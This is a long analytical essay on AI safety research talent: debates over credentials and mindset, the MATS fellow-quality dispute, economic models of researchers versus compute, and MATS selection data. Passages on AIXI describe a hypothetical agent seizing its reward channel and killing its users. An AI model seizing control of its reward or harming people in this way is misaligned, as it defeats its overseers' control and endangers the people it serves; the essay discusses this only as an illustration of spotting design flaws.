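Employers who judge people by their work still have to recognise good work. This is harder in safety research because a careful experiment may have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. Some people in the field think the main shortage is of people with certain habits of thought, which neither doctorates nor engineering jobs reliably teach.

The best-known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He never attended college, according to Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

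### Yudkowsky on skill and credentials

An early essay by Yudkowsky on who should program a "seed AI", an AI that improves its own design, seems to have put people off. One reader remembered it as telling anyone with an IQ below 9,000 to only give the institute money, but admitted that the number was their own interpretation. In December 2009, the institute reported in its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that more than one brilliant person had never got in touch because they doubted they were good enough.

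In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky was more specific about the people he wanted, who could read a mathematical design for an AI and see what it would do in the real world. One example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximise its reward. Someone with this skill would see from the equations that the agent would try to take control of its reward channel. They would also see that it might drop an anvil on its own head, because the design treats the agent as separate from its surroundings.

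In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that his lack of a PhD was rarely the real reason people dismissed his ideas about superintelligence, though many cited it and some advised him to get one. He thought most people rejected the ideas at once because they sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and looked for a justification only when someone asked for one. The same people didn't mention his lack of a doctorate when he wrote about human rationality. He expected that if he got one, they would object that he didn't have tenure at a major university. He guessed that it would take roughly a Nobel Prize for credentials alone to overcome a stranger's first impression.

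Yudkowsky's main example was Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines at the scale of molecules. Critics told Drexler to supply technical details or come back with a doctorate. Drexler spent six years doing both, but Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics had changed their minds. A version of the essay on the website Read the Sequences adds that the institute's critics were no more impressed after it appointed a professor, Ben Goertzel, as director of research. Only famous supporters, such as the investor Peter Thiel, seemed to help.

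These examples are weak evidence. Critics whom Drexler persuaded may have stopped objecting without telling anyone, and hiring a professor doesn't answer a complaint about Yudkowsky's own training. One commenter had a simpler explanation, which was that people accepted Yudkowsky's writing on rationality because they could try the advice and see whether it worked. Readers can't test claims about superintelligence that way, so they look for signs that the author has been wrong before and learned from it. The commenter thought a real doctorate would give Yudkowsky that experience and improve his ideas as well as his reputation.

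Yudkowsky said there were good reasons to get a doctorate, but he called winning over sceptics a bad one. In a comment under *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he said he would be willing to write a thesis under what he called the old rules, which required students to prove they could do something original.

### Karnofsky's request for outside evidence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted some outside evidence that the institute's staff were good at something difficult, though he didn't ask for a doctorate. In an interview with the institute, GiveWell (2011) defined an impressive achievement as one that many people have attempted and few have managed, and saw little of that kind there.

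Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012 and advised against donating to it. A reader reposted the part about competence as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. In it, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, and that he found no compelling evidence that they were. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he pointed out that someone can write sensible essays about basketball without playing it well. He would have given more weight to a successful business, a prestigious award or a clear innovation.

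Karnofsky expected this unsupported belief to lead staff to blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning instead of re-examining their own, to hire people who already shared their assumptions, and to put too much confidence in untested theories. He thought several of these problems had already appeared. He was also bothered by a theft of almost $119,000 in 2009, when the institute's budget was about $541,000.

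The famous supporters didn't reassure him, because Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed from their public remarks to disagree with the institute about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a more convincing supporter. According to the institute, he spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas, found none and became a donor. In a published conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. Looks had told other developers at a conference to listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Looks could judge the technical claims, but a single remark is a weak endorsement.

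Luke Muehlhauser, now at Coefficient Giving, had recently become the institute's executive director when he commented on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He largely accepted its criticism of the institute's past competence. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. One reader worried that if the staff had ignored basic books on running a non-profit, they might also have ignored the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

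Muehlhauser disputed Karnofsky's way of measuring rationality. He cited psychological research in which rationality predicted success in life only weakly, and said that forecasts thirty years ahead can't provide quick feedback. Karnofsky replied that rationality strongly predicts success among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters. Even if Karnofsky was right, a successful business would show good general judgement, not an ability to foresee how an AI will fail. But people who get no feedback on their main work have more reason to test their judgement on something else.

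### How could anyone observe the right habits?

Yudkowsky put the most emphasis on the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. An interviewer could test for it by giving candidates a safety proposal with a known flaw. AIXI would make a good question, because its behaviour follows from its definition and a mathematician can check the answer. Even so, people may dispute who has seen the flaw. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A reader reported that Hutter denied having said this. Plans for future systems are even harder to use as tests, because nobody can yet define those systems exactly, and the interviewer may simply favour candidates who share their worries.

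Researchers also need to be able to work without a set problem, which matters most for Connectors. A trial can partly show whether someone has this ability. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), the institute planned to choose altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined people, try them for three months and keep the best few. One commenter objected that a highly rational person might be too uncertain about morality to seem altruistic.

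More recently, one MATS mentor chose fellows who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling pressure to produce anything. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship in much the same way and believed it had led to deeper thinking later, though the internship itself produced only some blog posts. A three-month programme can show whether someone copes with so much freedom, but probably not whether they choose good problems. Fellows also need something to show employers at the end.

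The habit of caring whether a result bears on the danger is the easiest to fake. Anyone can claim to care, but giving something up for it, such as a higher salary or a promising project that turns out not to matter, is better evidence. A recruiter who helped run AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 described what can happen without such evidence. The recruiter's clearest effect on any participant was persuading someone who had seemed uninterested to work on AI safety. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

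### The dispute over MATS fellows

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should encourage more people to start organisations. He described the style of thinking most attuned to AI catastrophe as sceptical, risk-averse and focused on theory. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, criticised the post and then MATS itself. He said that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. He conceded that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but thought they contributed less to the field.

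Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience. He reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, had all risen, though he had no charts ready. He agreed that fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and thought this was good. MATS had offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but they attracted less interest than its seminars. More and more mentors mainly wanted people who could carry out research. Kidd said most of the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to think fellows could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

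Kidd also pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Habryka answered that the rate would also fall if MATS were attracting more people who had learned to look suitable.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A programme has 100 places and a test that passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. It chooses at random among those who pass.

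| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 2,300 |
| Suitable applicants | 150 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 120 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 15 | 210 |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 4.3% |
| Share of places going to suitable people | 89% | 43% |

The programme becomes almost eight times as selective, yet its fellows get much worse. Judging by Kidd's other measures, technical skill at MATS is unlikely to have fallen so steeply. Those measures give little evidence of whether fellows understand the danger, which none of them tests directly.

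Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly supported each side, saying that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer very impressive fellows but also fewer very incompetent ones. They said most people in the later cohort were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts might have been worse on average but more varied, and so produced more exceptional people. Kidd could then be right about the average, and Habryka could also be right that the field has lost something if exceptional people do most of the important work.

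The former fellow proposed asking applicants a few questions without access to the internet or AI, such as why an AI trained through rewards might start to seek power. A critic replied that people can build good research tools without believing in existential risk, and that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Another participant objected that an engineer who doesn't care about the danger will usually take a better-paid job elsewhere. The critic later partly agreed, saying that mentors may choose whoever will finish their current project, so MATS itself might need to consider applicants' long-term commitment. The critic still thought applicants could easily prepare for the proposed questions.

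MATS could change what its fellows think about by choosing different mentors. Kidd thought Habryka was mostly seeing a shift among mentors from theory to experiments. He also expected strategic knowledge to become more valuable again as AI takes over more of the Iterators' work. Nobody in the exchange had measured how well fellows understood the danger, so the claim about half of them is Habryka's impression, which Kidd and the former fellow only partly shared.

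### Who can correct people with the right mindset?

If nobody can measure the right way of thinking, people who believe they have it can dismiss any critic for lacking it. Karnofsky thought the institute was already doing this. Yudkowsky's essay on credentials is easy to misuse in the same way, since it encourages readers to look past the reasons opponents give. He tried to prevent this by telling both sides to ask themselves whether their stated reason was the real one, and by warning that discussions deteriorate quickly when people psychoanalyse each other in public.

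The field has suffered for seeming closed to criticism. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of it as of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people accuse them of helping to destroy the world but offer no standard argument for them to answer. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the question. One reader replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the relevant behaviour may not appear in advance. That may be true, but people could defend a mistaken theory the same way.

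Researchers who seem to lack the right mindset may have a different standard of evidence. A reply to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that some of them are more cautious about accepting unusual conclusions. Someone who already accepts that the danger is real sees them as making bad decisions about it.

Requiring credentials wouldn't settle such disagreements. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are both eminent AI researchers, yet they disagree so much about how dangerous AI is that at least one must be badly wrong.

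A more promising answer is to let people with the mindset look for problems and let others check whether they are real. Someone with an unusual eye for failure should be able to predict how a method will go wrong before anyone tries it, or point to a flaw that a sceptic can confirm. Outsiders have checked some of Yudkowsky's philosophy in this way. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong* agreed that Yudkowsky had made a subtle error about the philosopher David Chalmers's views on consciousness. But the commenter noted that the academic philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thought Yudkowsky's work on decision theory might be publishable after revision, in a discipline whose top journals reject more than 95% of submissions.

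Habryka was willing to have his own judgement tested in a similar way. He was far more pessimistic than Kidd about several new safety organisations, and offered a bet that a small panel of trusted outsiders would settle after five years. Kidd suggested comparing the later work of people from different training programmes. If those programmes also recorded how well each person understood the danger on arrival, and withheld the answers from mentors and assessors, the comparison could show whether that understanding leads to better safety research.

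## Would more researchers speed up AI research?

Nearly everyone in the disputes so far assumes that more of the right people would speed up AI research. The size of the speedup depends on what else those people need.

### What researchers say they need

In the summer of 2022, CSET asked American AI researchers what held back their work (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). It contacted about 31,000 people. Most had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and almost 4,000 worked in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of the people who completed the survey worked at universities.

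Respondents chose the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, then rated how important various factors were to its success. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

These ratings show that skill matters, but not that it is scarce. Every project needs skilled people, usually including the respondent, but many don't need large amounts of compute. Researchers were also judging the importance of their own profession.

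Asking respondents what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled comes closer to identifying a bottleneck. Hiring came first for 52%, who wanted either researchers or programmers and engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

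Fewer than 2% of the people contacted answered the survey, and they may not be typical. The survey also took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and AI companies have grown enormously since then.

More seriously, few respondents seem to have worked on the largest models. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and CSET reports that they more often chose it as their first purchase. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits work on large general-purpose models, but say this affects only a small minority of researchers. That minority includes the people whose salaries and job offers make up much of the evidence for a talent shortage. The survey is therefore better evidence about an ordinary university group than about OpenAI.

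Researchers also choose projects that suit the equipment they have, which can hide a shortage of compute. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately picked work that didn't depend on it, adding that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

A larger survey a year later seems to point the other way. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading venues, or 15% of those it reached. Some of them estimated how much less progress AI would have made if only half as much of a given input had been available over the previous decade. The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the price of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

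In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), survey respondents thought AI progress would have slowed the most if computing prices had fallen half as much, and the least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. Opinions varied widely, though, and suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

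The five cuts are also hard to compare. Suppose the price of computing fell 90% over the decade. If it had fallen only half as much, by 45%, a dollar would have bought less than a fifth as much computing as it really did. On that reading, respondents were comparing the loss of half the researchers with the loss of more than four-fifths of the compute, and unsurprisingly thought the second was worse.

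The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because the first asked mainly about respondents' own projects and the second about the whole field. A professor who gains a student can finish a project sooner, but the student might otherwise have worked for a colleague. When CSET asked about the whole field, compute came first there too. Of its respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, and 32% strongly agreed that the growing number of researchers had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute, 35% for more researchers and 53% for better algorithms. Since people still invented most algorithms in 2022, respondents may have thought that a few good ideas mattered more than a larger workforce.

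Neither survey asked the people who run research at the largest companies what they would gain from more staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking these managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

### How easily can researchers replace compute?

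Economists have a standard formula for turning such estimates into a measure of how well one input replaces another:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is the number of researchers and C is the amount of compute. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of researchers relative to compute. r determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r).

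The elasticity is high if extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for example by planning experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. It is low if every idea needs its own large experiment, because extra researchers then have no compute to test their ideas. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a), the same form as the simple model used to explain how high pay can coexist with a compute bottleneck.

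Suppose a = 0.5, compute stays fixed and the number of researchers doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The researchers' term falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the compute term stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.75. Output rises from 1 to 1/0.75, an increase of about 33%. The table gives the rise in output for other elasticities and larger increases in staff.

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
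|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 333% | No limit |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 19% | 19% |

Doubling the staff helps noticeably in every row, and the gain differs little between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 2. The rows differ more when the staff grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.2, the first doubling gives the company almost all the benefit it can get from hiring, and further hires add almost nothing without more chips.

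For a very small increase in researchers, the elasticity makes no difference. One per cent more researchers adds about 0.5% to output in every row, because the weight, a, is 0.5. The weight therefore determines whether people or compute are the bottleneck today, which changes at a rate set by the elasticity as a company hires.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research budgets on compute and the rest on staff. If the companies spend their money well, those shares equal the weights, so a, the weight on researchers, is about one-third. Doubling the researchers would then add 26% to output at an elasticity of 1, 20% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.2. Doubling the compute would add 59% at an elasticity of 1. By the percentage definition, compute is the bottleneck at these companies.

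But with those shares, doubling the compute also costs twice as much as doubling the staff. A company that spends well should gain about the same from its last dollar on either, since otherwise it would move money from one to the other. This doesn't hold if one of them isn't available at the going price. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic has said demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Employers who can't fill research posts describe the same shortage of people.

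### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could set off runaway progress without more chips, but their data come from companies whose researchers were human. They have 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

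Their method estimates the elasticity from how companies' purchases respond to changes in prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If the elasticity is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher, so its compute bill will double relative to its wage bill. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and its compute bill will shrink relative to its wage bill.

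Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in two ways. With raw compute as the input, the estimate is 2.58, which means the two are very good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

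The results differ because raw compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies increased their spending on compute relative to wages. They were replacing people with compute if they were responding to its falling price, but if they were responding to the rising cost of experiments, they kept paying because researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

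The data can't show which version is right. The head counts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest because Whitfill and Wu relied on a single news report. It said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

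Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. That implies a ratio of experiments to training of nine to one, whereas the news report gave one to three, though the two sources may define research and training differently. The ratio's exact value wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

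Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and ways of calculating prices, and considered the results similar. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it, but the first fell to 1.49 for the years from 2020, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, with another method of pricing compute. The second estimate's stability is less reassuring than it looks, because the same figures for training compute appear on both sides of its equation.

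One argument against the first version is that accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if researchers and raw compute were the right inputs. Against the second version, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer experiments at that scale than ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

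Researchers may avoid large experiments by testing ideas on small models, stopping bad runs early or finding methods that use less compute per run. This works only for ideas that behave the same way at every size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some improvements help only in large models, but says the evidence is shaky that this creates a compute bottleneck. The real elasticity probably lies between the two estimates and depends on the kind of research. A more efficient way to run existing code may need very little testing at scale, while a new design for the whole model may need a lot.

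A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 results inconclusive. The best evidence would come from giving teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomising only the compute. They also propose checking whether advances come mostly from the laboratories with the most chips or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

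Estimates from other industries can serve as a rough substitute. Forethought cites an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would then raise research output by 38%. Forethought expects AI research to be more flexible than manufacturing, because AI researchers can learn from small experiments in a way that a factory can't learn from making miniature products. Even if that is wrong and the elasticity is only 0.7, a company could still benefit considerably from doubling its research staff.

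### Why twice the people don't make twice the discoveries

The formula assumes that doubling both researchers and compute doubles research effort. Discoveries may not arrive twice as fast, however, because two teams may unknowingly test the same idea or race to solve the same problem. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and account for it by raising research effort to a power, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

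If λ were 0.7, an invented figure, doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 62% instead of 100%. Doubling only the researchers, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, would speed it up by 22% instead of 33%. Managers' answers to Cunningham and colleagues' third question, about doubling everything, would help measure this loss.

Duplication is probably worse between companies than within them, since competitors keep their methods secret. It can still be useful, because a second team may catch the first team's mistake or succeed where it failed.

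Some work also has to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's early GPT papers, couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones.

Discoveries also become harder as a field uses up the easy ones. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Each brought a large gain, but researchers could make each discovery only once. A company that hires many people at once therefore gets a burst of progress, then slows again because the remaining problems are harder.

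The growth rates in Ho and Whitfill allow a rough estimate of how much such a burst of hiring would add to research effort. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3 times a year and its spending on compute about 3.7 times. With weights of one-third on staff and two-thirds on compute, and an elasticity of 1, its research effort has roughly tripled each year. Doubling its staff once, on top of its normal hiring, would raise its research effort by 26%, about as much as two and a half months of its usual growth. If growth then continued at the same rate, the company would stay about that far ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

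This is only an illustration, since it counts all staff as researchers and ignores ideas from outside the company. A lead of two and a half months may matter a great deal to a company in a close race, but it is much smaller than "twice the researchers" suggests, and a lower elasticity would shrink it further.

All these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same objection, that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may not be able to replace one genius.

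There is little evidence on how much the quality of researchers matters. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers who compared two imaginary workforces, one in which everyone was as good as a company's median employee and one in which everyone was as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. These are only eight guesses, and people at the top of a profession may overrate its best members. But even half that effect would be far larger than the gain from doubling the number of average researchers in any row of the table above. A company could then be short of exceptional researchers while having little use for additional average ones.

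### Why safety research may be different

Nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity for safety research, and doing so would be hard because the field has no agreed measure of progress. A fellowship's budget gives some idea of what such work needs. Anthropic pays its safety fellows $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. Fellows mostly use open models, or commercial ones that anyone can pay to query. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers.

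Compute makes up nearly half the combined cost of stipend and compute, so this research depends on it. But the amounts are small enough that a funder can easily pay for more researchers and more compute at the same time. Compute for 100 more fellows would cost $18 million a year, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI safety in 2026. When researchers and compute both double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity, so it hardly matters which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right. Theoretical researchers need even less compute.

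Safety researchers who study the largest models inside AI companies, however, use the same chips as everyone else there. Gan's economic model starts with a company that devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Under these assumed shares, moving one percentage point from capabilities to safety would give safety researchers 20% more compute and capabilities researchers only 2% less, so a company may have room to make such a shift. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a much larger share, 20% of the compute it had secured to date, to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. Its leaders evidently didn't think this research could rely on people alone.

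More researchers could also do more for safety because the field is so small. METR's staff describe important questions that nobody has time to study, and newcomers who take them up won't duplicate existing work. But if funders support only a few kinds of research, as Ryan Carey complained, new researchers will crowd into the same areas.

Outside the companies, the shortage of supervisors may limit safety research much as compute limits capabilities research. The same formula applies if C stands for supervisors and L for the juniors who work under them. If juniors achieve little without a supervisor, the elasticity is close to zero once every supervisor is fully occupied.

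## Do degrees and tests predict who will do good research?

Employers use degrees, coding tests, publications and interviews to choose junior researchers, but they rarely publish any check on whether the people they chose went on to do good research. The best evidence from AI safety is an analysis of MATS's selection process that compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings of them.

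The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. One of its 31 short reports, MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits "Sanyu" with re-running part of the data. Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to MATS's staff profile, *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The data include mentors' ratings of individual fellows, so the analysis almost certainly comes from MATS. Its technical notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so AI probably did much of the work. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, which are more reliable.

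### How MATS chose its fellows

About 2,200 people applied to MATS's tenth programme, held in summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). They described their background and chose the kinds of research that interested them. A language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum standard, then graded the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the overall score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 high scorers could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers.

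Mentors reviewed their own applicants in the seventh and eighth cohorts, and MATS added some central review for the ninth. Mentors had not yet rated the tenth cohort when the analysis appeared, so the evidence on performance comes from the earlier cohorts.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

Applicants to all three earlier cohorts took the same timed CodeSignal programming test. We can measure how well it predicted admission by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The AUC is 0.5 for a test that predicts no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

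The table, from MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, also gives the correlation between fellows' test scores and their mentors' ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means higher scorers did not tend to get better or worse ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
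| Eighth | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well but did not predict performance. No single cohort is large enough to establish the lack of a relationship with performance, because with 70 fellows chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. Across the three cohorts, however, the correlation averages about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.06, so any positive relationship among fellows is probably very slight.

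In the eighth cohort, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for safety knowledge and for commitment to the mission (−0.33 in both cases). This may simply be because excellent programmers could get in without knowing much about safety, while weaker programmers had to impress someone in another way. Learning to program seems unlikely to make people care less about AI risk.

### Why a useful test can look useless

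Suppose 25 people apply to a programme, one with each combination of a coding score from 1 to 5 and a research judgement score from 1 to 5. Their later performance equals their coding score plus twice their judgement score. The programme doesn't know this formula and admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 8.

| Coding | Judgement | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
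| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Among all 25 applicants, each extra point in coding adds a point to performance, and the correlation between the two is 0.45. Among the six people admitted, the correlation is zero. The weakest programmer admitted, with a coding score of 3, got in only because of perfect judgement and performs at 13. The two fellows with a coding score of 4 also average 13, as do the three with a score of 5.

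If the programme decided coding was irrelevant and chose six people on judgement alone, it would take the five who scored 5 and one at random from those who scored 4. Average performance would fall from 13 to about 12.7. Coding skill was useful all along, but the programme had already used it to choose people.

This is an example of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers measure it only among people already selected. In the simplest case, an employer hires on one test alone. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those hired, as a fraction of the spread among applicants, then the correlation among those hired is

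r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates that hiring the top half of applicants on a test reduces the spread of scores to 60% of its original size. A correlation of 0.40 between test scores and job performance among all applicants would then appear as 0.25 among the people hired.

Range restriction can't explain every case where a test predicts poorly. Sackett and colleagues show that when employers choose people on some other basis, the spread of test scores usually shrinks by less than a tenth. MATS's mentors considered far more than the coding test, but they were presumably also choosing for other things that improve performance, which creates the same trade-off as in the example.

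The AUCs imply a correlation of about 0.45 between coding scores and whatever led to admission. If admission was based on qualities that correlate 0.5 with performance, which is a guess, the average correlation of −0.09 between coding scores and performance among fellows would correspond very roughly to 0.1 among all applicants, with a margin from zero to 0.24. The coding test is probably a weak predictor, but it may have some value.

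The analysis recommends that MATS drop the CodeSignal test or give it less weight. MATS still tests programming in some form. For the cohort starting in January 2027, all applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants for experimental research may also face assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

### Did education make a difference?

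MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how much of the variation in mentors' ratings can be explained by a combination of facts about each fellow. For the seventh cohort, these were coding score, level of education, and counts of the skills in which a language model judged the applicant familiar, practised or expert. For the next two cohorts, the analysis added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on safety.

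A model with many inputs and data on few people will explain some variation by chance, even if its inputs are random numbers. The fourth column of the table shows how much chance alone would explain on average, assuming the model had five inputs for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. The last column shows the figures after the standard correction for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from random numbers | Corrected figure |
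|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% | 24% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS's written summary puts the explained share of the variation in ratings below 25% in every cohort, but two of the three uncorrected figures are 25% or higher. Its broader conclusion is still right, since most of the variation remains unexplained. No feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

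In the seventh cohort, the coding score, education and skill counts together did no better than random numbers. The later models did better once they included the reviewers' scores. In the separate comparison that names Sanyu, reviewers' scores alone explained 16% of the variation in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth, while the automated skill counts explained 5% and 6%, about what chance would produce. This gives some support to the view that employers should judge people by their earlier work, though degrees may have influenced the reviewers' scores. References from AI safety organisations, which employers trust most, added nothing once the reviewers' scores were known.

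A doctorate may still make people better researchers, despite the weak result for education. Applicants' education varied widely, with 35% of applicants to the ninth cohort at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. But an undergraduate who gets into MATS has probably shown something exceptional to make up for having less training. Undergraduates and people with doctorates could therefore earn similar ratings even if a doctorate would make any of them a better researcher.

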